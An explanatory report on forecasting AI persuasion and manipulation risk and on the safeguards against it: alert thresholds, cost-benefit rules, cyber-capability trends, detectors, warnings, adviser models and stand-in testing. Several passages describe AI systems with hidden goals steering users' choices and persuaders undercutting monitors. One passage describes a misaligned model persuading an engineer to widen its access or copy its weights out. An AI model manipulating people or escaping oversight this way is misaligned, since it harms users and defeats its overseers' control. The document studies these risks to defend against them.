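A one-round test can make a strong persuader look much like a weak one, and longer interaction may reveal the difference. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had various models try to persuade a small language model. Their average gains in a single round ranged from almost nothing to 0.23 on the study's scale, but DeepSeek-R1 achieved 1.27 over three rounds. A small language model is a poor substitute for a person, so the result may not hold for people.

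Repeated conversations might shift real people's views less than one would expect. In the levers study, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose a chatbot talks to a user once a month, and each conversation adds 10 points to whatever is left from before. The shift after successive conversations would be 10, 14, 15.6 and so on, approaching 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points, so it would end up at most two-thirds larger than after one conversation. This assumes that each conversation works as well as the first. Later ones could be weaker as arguments run out, or stronger if the user comes to trust the chatbot, and nobody has tested this for long enough to know.

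Trust is probably the best reason to doubt that persuasive ability has a low ceiling. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. Users will have good reason to believe an adviser that is usually right, so the main question is whether they will notice when something is wrong. A man who has followed a chatbot's sound tax advice for three years may accept its advice on a pension without hearing any argument, so limits on how far arguments can move people would not protect him.

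Voice and video seem less likely to cause a jump in persuasive ability, at least in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A voice may matter more in a romance scam, where the victim has to believe that someone loves them.

A trend based on conversations with one chatbot would not capture the danger of several AI agents working together, for instance by posing as independent investors who all recommend the same fund. Shanghai AI Lab tests whether groups of agents can commit fraud but does not rate the risk, because it does not think the risk can be judged from a model's abilities alone.

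### Whether sudden gains are real

Researchers disagree about whether abilities ever appear suddenly in AI models or only seem to because of how they are measured. Suppose a scammer must succeed at ten steps to complete a scam, from getting a reply to having the victim approve the transfer. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of completing the scam is the chance of success at one step raised to the tenth power.

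| Model | Success at each step | Success at the whole scam |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6% |
| B | 70% | 2.8% |
| C | 80% | 11% |
| D | 90% | 35% |

Each model is 10 percentage points better than the last at each step of the scam. Someone who measures the steps sees this steady progress and could have predicted model D's success rate, but counting only completed scams shows two almost harmless models and then a rapid rise.

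Sceptics about sudden gains would say that the jump comes from an all-or-nothing measure, and that a finer one would have given plenty of warning. Others can reply that the jump in harm is real even if the underlying progress is smooth, because victims lose money only when the whole scam works. These positions are compatible, and together they imply that a developer should measure success at each step of a scam to forecast the danger, and success at the whole scam to know how much harm to expect.

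The 2024 study of single messages shows a similar pattern. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 for writing a coherent message on the assigned topic and side had no estimated persuasive effect, but between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence of a jump with model size, because a straight line fitted the relationship between persuasiveness and the logarithm of size as well as more flexible curves did.

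The choice of measure can change which model looks more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Grok 4 was less persuasive than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage when participants' answers were scored on a five-point scale, but more persuasive when the researchers counted only whether participants ended up agreeing with the model's position. The choice of measure can also hide improvement. OpenAI's old ChangeMyView test reported percentiles, so once a model scored near the 90th, later models could score only slightly higher even if they were much more persuasive.

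Measuring the steps does not help with a step nobody has thought to measure, such as remembering what a victim said six months earlier.

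## How early a warning must come

With even a rough forecast of capability growth, a developer can work out how low its alert threshold has to be. An alert is useful only if it leaves time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the danger level. Some of that time is lost if a model crosses the alert threshold just after a round of tests, because nobody finds out until the next round. The developer then has to build the safeguards while its models keep improving.

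### The timing condition

The alert level must therefore lie below the danger level by at least the growth rate multiplied by the sum of the testing interval and the time needed to build safeguards:

A ≤ D − g × (T + B)

Here A is the alert level, D is the danger level, g is the growth per quarter, T is the number of quarters between tests, and B is the number of quarters it takes to build the safeguards.

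Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when a conversation with it shifts opinions by an average of 30 points on a 100-point scale. Scores rise by 3 points a quarter, the developer tests every two quarters, and the safeguards take three quarters to build. The alert level can then be no higher than

30 − 3 × (2 + 3) = 15 points.

In the worst case, a model scores just under 15 and triggers no warning. By the next test, two quarters later, the latest model scores 21 and the developer starts work. It finishes the safeguards three quarters after that, just as scores reach 30.

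If scores rise by 6 points a quarter instead, the alert level falls to 30 − 6 × 5 = 0. Even a model with no measurable effect would trigger the alert, so the developer has to start work based on a forecast, before it has measured any effect. At that rate, someone who supports thresholds should also want safeguards built in advance.

Persuasive ability seems to have grown much more slowly. The average shift rose from 10.6 points among the leading models of early 2025 to 13.9 in experiments about a year later. At that rate, roughly 0.8 points a quarter, the alert level could be set at 26. GPT-4o improved faster between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions, by about 1.5 points a quarter, which would put the alert level at 22.5.

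But the danger level of 30 is invented, and no study has established what average shift would be dangerous. If the danger level were 18, growth of 0.8 points a quarter would put the alert at 14, about where models already are.

### Pausing, testing more often and building early

Google sets its alert thresholds to cover the gap between tests, but not the time needed to build safeguards. It was most explicit about this in its first framework, from May 2024. Google aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and whenever effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in data and algorithms, had grown sixfold. It wanted the tests to give a warning at least one such interval before a model reached the danger level. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps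 such as running more precise tests.

A developer can make up for a late alert by pausing. If the developer in the example sets its alert at 24 points, it may not notice anything until a model reaches 30, and it then has to hold that model back for three quarters while it builds the safeguards. Any building time that the buffer doesn't cover could delay a release, and the company must be willing to accept that delay while its rivals keep releasing models.

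In 2025, Anthropic's rules required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices. The six-month limit matters for persuasion because post-training alone seems to have produced GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness.

In the example, building safeguards early helps more than testing more often. If scores rise 6 points a quarter, testing every quarter instead of every two quarters raises the alert level from 0 to 6. Having the safeguards ready in advance raises it to 18.

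### Weighing the cost of acting for nothing

The timing condition is of limited use to a developer that cannot tell whether its model is already dangerous. It then has to weigh the risk of acting too late against the cost of acting for nothing. A standard rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the loss that the safeguard would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the safeguard.

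Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that fraudsters could use its new model to manipulate victims on a large scale. If they can, a safeguard would prevent £200 million of losses over the next year. It would cost £6 million, counting staff, lost customers and the inconvenience to honest users. The expected saving is 0.05 × £200 million = £10 million, which is more than the cost, so the developer should adopt the safeguard.

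If banks could recover three-quarters of the stolen money, the safeguard would prevent only £50 million of lasting loss. The expected saving would be £2.5 million, so the developer should wait.

When to act also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the safeguard. Suppose the money is unrecoverable after all, but a better test will show in three months whether the model is dangerous. Acting now rather than in three months prevents a quarter of the year's losses, an expected saving of £2.5 million. A monitor that the developer can switch off costs £1.5 million for those three months, so it is worth having. But if the safeguard is a permanent redesign that costs £6 million whatever the test finds, the developer should wait for the result.

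Most people cannot say whether the chance of danger is 4% or 7%, but they may be able to say whether it is above the break-even point. In the first version of the example, that point is £6 million ÷ £200 million, or 3%. For someone who starts at 20%, a null result from a test that misses half of all dangerous models lowers the chance to about 12%, so the safeguard is still worth its cost. A null result from a test that misses only a tenth of them lowers it to 2.6%, just below the break-even point, so going without the safeguard is justified.

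The rule has two weaknesses. First, the company pays most of the cost but other people bear most of the loss, so a company that counts only its own losses will act too late. Second, if the possible loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost any precaution. For a loss of £200 billion, the break-even probability is 0.003%, and nobody can estimate the chance of dangerous manipulation that precisely.

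### How fast manipulation does harm, and whether anyone can undo it

Google recommends only moderate security for a manipulative model partly because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. If that is right, acting late does little harm. How well this holds depends on the kind of manipulation.

In an election, persuasion can be slow, but the harm happens on a fixed date. Among voters who talked to a chatbot before the 2024 American election, only about a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. This fading protects an election from a campaign that ends months before the vote, but does little against one that runs in the last week. If investigators needed three weeks to expose a covert last-week campaign, they would finish after the vote. Courts can occasionally undo the result. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round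 of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign, but Romanians did not elect a president until May 2025.

In a fraud, the manipulation may take weeks, while the payment takes seconds. Those weeks give a monitor a good chance to step in, but only if it can recognise a fraud before anyone mentions a payment. Refunds make the harm look more reversible than it is. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. This moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and the fraudster keeps the money. Under the decision rule, a refund counts as recovery only if somebody gets the money back from the fraudster.

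A gradual shift in opinion fits Google's description best. The chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks shifted their opinions by about one percentage point, and people can change their minds back. Even if such shifts added up without fading, which is unlikely, they would total only six or seven points in a year.

People have to notice the shift before they can correct it. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could easily miss the first few months of the shift. Even if polls showed a change, people could not tell from them what caused it, because outside an experiment there is no control group that used a different chatbot. Laws passed in the meantime would also stay in force after opinion drifted back.

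So the claim is true of the persuasion more often than of the harm. A slow harm justifies a later alert only if people can detect it and respond before it is complete. Of these three cases, a covert shift in opinion is probably the slowest to develop and the hardest to detect.

### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

AI companies have already had inconclusive tests in other domains, and have mostly responded by adding safeguards before they had an answer. Under Google DeepMind's policy, if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards.

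Google took this approach with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the company released the model with monitoring, account bans and filters for dangerous answers in place. By November 2025 it had found that the model was below the weapons threshold, so the safeguards were unnecessary by the framework's standard, but Google could not have known this in August without delaying the release.

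Anthropic had faced a similar situation in May 2025. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to need no extra protection, but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next leading model whether or not the model turned out to need them, because it wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in getting them right.

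Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after Claude Sonnet 3.7, with classifiers that check conversations in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required these protections, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary. Three months is a fairly short time to build them, but Anthropic had published research on the classifiers before Sonnet 3.7 came out.

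OpenAI had less notice in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had run the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened its internal security and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. In November it rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical.

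The caution was probably unnecessary for Deep Think and well justified for Astra. Neither company could tell at the time of its decision whether the caution was needed, which is the best argument for safeguards that a developer can withdraw.

These cases also add a delay to the timing condition if a developer waits for a firm answer on whether a model has crossed a threshold before it starts building safeguards. Anthropic observed in 2025 that deciding this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. Google took up to three months to decide about Deep Think. In the first example, an extra three months would lower the alert level from 15 to 12.

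Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic found that precaution worked inside the company without placing an unreasonable burden on it, but did little to persuade anyone else. A company that says only that it cannot rule out a danger gives governments and competitors a weak reason to act.

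### Cyber ability between April and December 2026

The timing condition also depends on an estimate of growth, and recent experience with cyberattacks shows how quickly such an estimate can go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI reported on soon afterwards, substantially exceeded both trends.

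When an ability grows by doubling, the developer has to divide the danger level instead of subtracting from it. Suppose the danger level is a 40-hour task, and testing and building together take 15 months:

- Doubling every 8 months: 40 ÷ 2^(15/8) ≈ 11 hours
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 40 ÷ 2^(15/4.7) ≈ 4.4 hours

Three months of new data would have cut the alert level by more than half. A developer that had set its alert level at 11 hours in November would have found in February that it should have started work on safeguards some time earlier.

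Progress on AISI's simulated company networks has accelerated similarly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. A developer that tested only new models would miss such a gain.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so a developer watching only this test would have seen scores go straight from 0% to 100%.

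Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any well-defended company, but they do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

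### What carries over to manipulation

AI will probably not improve at manipulation as quickly as it has at hacking. A model can try thousands of attacks on a computer and immediately check whether each one worked, but a person gets suspicious or bored after repeated attempts. Measured gains in persuasion have been much slower, and there may be a limit to how persuasive a model can become.

The risk of a bad growth estimate also applies to manipulation, where it is arguably greater. AISI based its first estimate on a long series of comparable tests and still had to revise it within three months. There are only a few comparable measurements for persuasion. A developer should therefore use the fastest growth it considers plausible rather than its best guess.

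Manipulation tests are also slower. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. An experiment on eight weeks of conversation takes at least that long, plus the time needed to find participants and get ethical approval. Anthropic's problem with laboratory trials, that stronger models arrive before the results do, would be hard to avoid in any study of long relationships with a chatbot.

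The "cannot rule out" standard is harder to transfer to manipulation. Existing manipulation tests are so limited that a strict reader could say they rule out nothing. Every model would then need safeguards, and the standard would no longer distinguish between models. Developers could avoid this by stating the probability of danger they will accept, such as the break-even point in the decision rule.

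Precautions against weapons also disrupt honest users less. Few customers need long, detailed help with making a weapon, the kind of help Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop. It did not try to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. A filter against manipulation would affect far more honest users, so a developer would need a higher probability of danger to justify one. A monitor that only flags conversations for review is less disruptive, so a developer can reasonably introduce it earlier.

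### Open-weight models

A determined criminal can get around one company's safeguards by switching to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. How long those safeguards delay him therefore depends on how far open models trail the leading closed ones.

For hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models is short and has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

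The open models were also cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far as some of the closed models. A fraud ring that runs thousands of conversations at once might prefer a slightly weaker model at that price.

AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, and nobody has measured the gap for manipulation. That gap could be shorter, because Llama 3.1 8B needed little extra training to match a leading OpenAI model.

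The lag can be added to the timing condition. Suppose banks and regulators need six quarters to prepare for widespread manipulative fraud, and start when a developer raises the alarm. If open models trail by two quarters, the danger reaches the public two quarters after the leading closed model becomes capable of it. With growth of 3 points a quarter and a test every two quarters, the alert must be no higher than

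30 − 3 × (2 + 6 − 2) = 12 points.

This warning threshold is lower than the 15 points that were enough for the company alone, because banks and regulators take longer to prepare. It drops by another point for each month that open models gain on closed ones.

A safeguard also prevents less loss when open models are available. In the earlier example, the safeguard cost £6 million a year and had an expected saving of £10 million. If the fraudsters can switch to an equally manipulative open model after six months, the expected saving falls to £5 million. Running the safeguard for the full year would then cost more than it is expected to save, but running it for only the first six months, at £3 million, would still be worthwhile.

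That calculation does not apply to a safeguard against sycophancy, which mostly protects the company's own users. They did not ask for a model that flatters them and have no reason to download one.

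## Safeguards that can be built and tested in advance

If a safeguard is ready before a model crosses the alert threshold, the developer doesn't have to leave time to build it and can set the threshold higher. But building early means guessing how the dangerous model will persuade people, and the developer may guess as badly as Beth Barnes did in 2021. It therefore helps to sort safeguards by whether they depend on knowing the persuasion technique.

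| Where the safeguard acts | Depends on knowing the technique | Works largely without knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training against listed techniques | Rules against hidden influence |
| Product | Detectors of manipulative wording | Limits on memory, investigation of linked accounts |
| People and institutions | Lessons about particular tactics | Labels, disclosure of aims, second opinions, shared decisions |

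### Training against known techniques

Developers can train a model to avoid any manipulative technique that they can describe and detect. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked language models to write propaganda and used a detector to find techniques such as name-calling, flag-waving and appeals to fear. The models used many of these techniques, but further training significantly reduced their use. Of the three training methods tested, the most effective was ORPO, which teaches a model to imitate good answers and avoid bad ones in a single step.

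The result doesn't show what a trained model does instead. In the 13,000 simulated conversations that Yue and colleagues collected, no model flatly denied a fact or doubled down on a lie, probably because ordinary safety training punishes this. The models more often confused the issue or reframed it. The instruction to respect the user's autonomy reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's emotional blackmail but raised its scores for obfuscation and tactical deception. Yue and colleagues think the higher scores may just reflect more cautious wording. The scores could also rise if discouraging obvious techniques led a model to use subtler ones.

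El-Sayed and colleagues suggest dividing persuasion into mechanisms and addressing the most harmful first. They rank deception as the most harmful and personalisation as the least, because fitting an honest argument to someone's interests does not impair their reasoning. To reduce gaslighting, for example, testers would try to elicit it from the model, train a classifier on the resulting transcripts, and penalise the model whenever the classifier detects it. This need not take much data, since in related safety work as few as 80 labelled examples produced a good classifier.

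Much of this training relies on human ratings, and raters may overlook manipulation or even reward it, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. A stronger persuader would worsen this problem. El-Sayed and colleagues propose giving raters AI assistants that point out manipulation. They also suggest interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because nobody has to judge a manipulative text by reading it. In 2024 they considered such methods seriously limited.

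Training can also have side effects. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a small model that, after training only on harmless persuasive arguments, tried to persuade people without being asked, including on harmful topics. A company that trains its assistant to sell gym memberships should therefore retest it on unrelated subjects.

### Rules against hidden influence

When a developer publishes a specification of how its model should behave, outsiders can check whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec bans political manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a broader rule, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude tries to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Because this rule is not limited to particular techniques, it would also cover new ones.

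The rule works only if training makes the model follow it. There is some evidence that training can do this for blatant requests, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused almost every request to persuade people on extreme topics. A customer who hides his purpose is harder to stop. He might ask for "warm reminders" to lonely subscribers without saying that he wants to keep them from cancelling.

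### Detectors, memory and linked accounts

A detector reads a conversation and flags manipulative messages. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models as detectors of patterns such as flattery and favouring a brand. The best was 92% accurate in the test used to select a detector. In the experiment itself, it missed about one in eight of the planned manipulations and flagged about one in four of the neutral messages. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the neutral messages, so most of those flags were probably false alarms.

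A detector with those error rates is accurate enough to trigger a note that users can dismiss, but not to block messages. It can also miss a persuader that selects true facts to mislead and avoids suspicious wording. Akbulut and colleagues found that the tactics it looks for inconsistently predict whether people change their minds.

Still, a manipulator that tries to avoid detection may be less persuasive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. When the chatbot promoted these books actively, 61% of people chose one. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 41%, still well above the 22% who chose one through an ordinary search page. A detector could therefore do some good even if it only forces a persuader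 to be subtle, though a more skilled persuader would probably lose less influence by hiding.

Limits on an AI's memory deprive it of personal information it could use to persuade, whatever its technique. The evidence that such limits would reduce manipulation is weak so far. Personalisation has added little to persuasion in most experiments, but those experiments gave the persuader far less information than a long-used assistant would have. A developer could let an assistant store useful facts, such as dietary preferences, without storing those that would help a manipulator most, though a skilled persuader might get the same information by asking.

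Investigators can also look for linked accounts. Two hundred accounts that open in the same week, keep the same working hours and request versions of the same argument look suspicious however persuasive the argument is. OpenAI has banned networks of this kind. But a better persuader might need fewer accounts, and a fraudster who spends two months on one victim leaves no such pattern.

### Labels that say only "this is AI"

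Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Shortly before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot and varied only what appeared on the screen around it.

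| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

This is a strong null result for the plain label, because the study ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People had noticed the label, as 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information because nearly everyone realised they were talking to an AI even without a label.

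*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same for written policy messages in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. A label might help more where people cannot otherwise tell that AI wrote the message, as with a fake suitor on a dating site, but the fraudster running the account has no reason to add one.

### Warnings about what the chatbot wants

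In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people the chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect. The disclosure was unusually complete, quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. A much vaguer warning may work about as well.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

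This is probably the best evidence for preparing early, because the general warning names no technique. It also fits older research on inoculation, in which people who have met a weak form of an argument resist a stronger one later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which this protection extended to arguments the lesson had not covered. Researchers have also shown about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second lessons about manipulation as advertisements.

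The protection could fail in several ways. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day. A company can lie about its chatbot's aim, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A strong persuader could also turn the warning to its advantage by praising the user's caution and inviting her to check two figures that are true but misleading.

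Warnings may also weaken useful persuasion, such as the conversations that led people to doubt conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand did not test this.

The timing of help may matter too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered some of their choices. Without help, people followed 72% of the steered recommendations. An alert at the moment of manipulation, which they could dismiss, lowered this to 54%. The rate was about 60% with a briefing beforehand and 63% with an alert that required a written reply, but neither differed reliably from no help. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

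In every group, most people flagged none of the manipulative messages, even though the dismissible alert changed what people chose. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor test of a safeguard.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface names the tactic in each manipulative reply, highlights the wording and explains the chatbot's possible aim. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who had the interface shifted 78% less towards that aim than those without it. An earlier version also had a side panel listing every tactic used so far, but the researchers removed the panel after the 12 people who tried that version rarely used it. Outside an experiment, telling users about a hidden aim would be harder because somebody would first have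 to discover it.

### Where warnings failed

Warning people about a chatbot's flattery has done little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as sure that they were right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment could have missed a small effect on how right they felt. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give a "false sense of protection".

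One explanation they offer is that the banner did not change how understood and cared for people felt. Someone can know that a compliment is insincere and still enjoy it. If so, a better banner will not help much, and the developer has to change the model, for example by having it ask questions before taking the user's side.

Warnings had little effect in the e-book experiment either. When Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist, since the sponsored books had been picked at random and were as good as the others. Warnings might work better when the recommendation is harmful, such as a ruinous investment.

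### A second opinion from another model

A second model can watch the conversation and advise the user privately. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 people who each made four decisions with an AI helper: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the helper had a hidden goal, which it achieved 65% of the time when people had no adviser and 30% of the time when they had one.

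The adviser was an older and weaker model than the helper, with general instructions and no special training. In simulations, advisers much weaker than the persuader still cut its success rate by 21 percentage points on average. This matters because a developer may have to use an older model to protect people from its newest one.

The adviser also made honest helpers 8.6 percentage points less effective. In the hiring task, it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. It also protected people least in that task, and the benefit there could be due to chance.

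A stronger persuader could prepare the user to ignore the adviser by saying early on that "these tools flag everything". It might also write messages that convince the adviser. An adviser that sees only the conversation cannot catch a well-told lie about a fund it knows nothing about. A search tool would help, and so would using an adviser model from a different company than the persuader's, because it is less likely to share the persuader's blind spots.

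### Decisions that one persuaded person cannot make

Institutions can also require more than one person to approve an important action, so that persuading one is not enough. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot has a 30% chance of convincing a finance manager to approve a payment. If a second manager must also approve it, and is just as persuadable but decides independently, the chance of convincing both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

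That assumes the managers decide independently. If the first manager, once convinced, argues the fraudster's case to the second and raises her chance of agreeing to 60%, the payment goes through 18% of the time. The second manager should therefore check the payment herself, preferably by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, rather than rely on her colleague's summary or the same assistant.

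A compulsory delay on large transfers works in a similar way, mostly by giving the customer time to mention the payment to somebody else. The effect of a conversation fades over weeks, so a one-day wait alone would not weaken it much.

None of the experiments in this section tested shared decisions or delays against an AI persuader. The case for them rests on this arithmetic and on their long use in banks, where clerks and managers have always been open to persuasion. Both safeguards can be set up without knowing the persuader's technique, and they also protect people from other companies' models. A patient persuader could still persuade the two managers separately, or talk the customer into making many payments that are each too small for the rule to cover.

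### Testing a safeguard on a stand-in

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that nobody considers dangerously manipulative. Testers can train a model to persuade and use it as a stand-in to find out whether a safeguard would hold against a stronger model.

The levers study showed that such training works even on a small model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive texts made it significantly better at changing attitudes. Further training on which texts people preferred brought no measurable gain. The researchers' method was cheap enough for many university laboratories.

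Testers can then give the stand-in advantages that a real persuader would lack, such as the participant's answers to a private questionnaire, a description of the safeguard, or several attempts on the same person. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) recommends such inside information so that the stand-in is at least as capable as the model it represents. It also recommends test subjects who are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible person the safeguard should protect. Paid volunteers will rarely meet that condition if the safeguard is for people in a crisis.

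The testers should vary the stand-in's strength and record how well the safeguard works at each level. The table gives invented results for a safeguard against fraud.

| Stand-in | Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model told to persuade | 20% | 8% | 60% |
| Model trained to persuade | 40% | 18% | 55% |
| The same, with private information | 60% | 36% | 40% |
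| The same, with three attempts | 80% | 64% | 20% |

A developer that had tested only the first two stand-ins might expect the share prevented to keep falling by 5 points at a time, and so predict that the strongest stand-in succeeds with 44% of protected people. The true figure is 64%. The useful result is the stand-in strength at which the safeguard stops working well, which a developer can find only by testing until the safeguard fails.

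Existing experiments give a few hints about how protection changes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked on both the more and the less persuadable half of their issues, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between topics. These results are encouraging, but in both experiments the topic varied more than the persuader's skill.

A stand-in also has limits that extra advantages cannot remove. It learns from existing examples of persuasion, so it is unlikely to reveal a technique nobody has seen. A stand-in that excels in ten-minute conversations may also be a poor substitute for a model that can pursue a plan for six months. A passing result therefore applies only up to the strength and conversation length tested.

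### The ethics of these trials

These trials are designed to mislead people, and a better stand-in increases the risk of harming someone. Researchers can limit the harm by keeping the stakes small and the requested action harmless. For example, El-Sayed and colleagues describe asking participants to download a fake virus that does nothing.

Informed consent is harder to obtain, because telling participants that the study is about manipulation gives them the kind of warning that halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Researchers often compromise by telling participants at the start that they may withhold some information, then explaining everything at the end.

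Researchers cannot assume that debriefing participants undoes the effect. After Salvi and colleagues told people which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points, though many of them may have liked the book. But if a stand-in has taught people something false about their health, researchers should check a few weeks later whether those people still believe it.

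Some tests are unacceptable to run on real people. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that tests of blackmail, bribery and coercion will require simulated targets. Yue and colleagues used simulated users for a similar reason.

*Emergent Persuasion* gives a laboratory reason to assume that a stand-in model trained to persuade people of harmless ideas may also try to persuade them of harmful ones. Laboratories should therefore restrict access to the model and delete it when the trials end.

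### What a manipulation safety case must show

A safety case combines such results into an argument that a reviewer can challenge. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote one for a model that works inside the company that built it and has goals its developers did not intend. Such a model might befriend an engineer and persuade him to widen its access or copy its weights to an outside server.

The simplest argument is that the model cannot do this. The paper's example of sufficient evidence is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task in a varied set of tests. If the model never succeeds, reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 attempts per task, because a model with a 0.1% success rate would have about a 1% chance of failing every one. Twenty tasks would take 92,000 conversations, many of which would need human participants.

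Even that result would not be enough evidence on its own. The paper also gives a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model copies out its weights as an example of an acceptable overall risk. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would stay within that limit only if it tried no more than once every thousand years. Both numbers are illustrative, but they show that the pass mark has to depend on how many chances the model will get.

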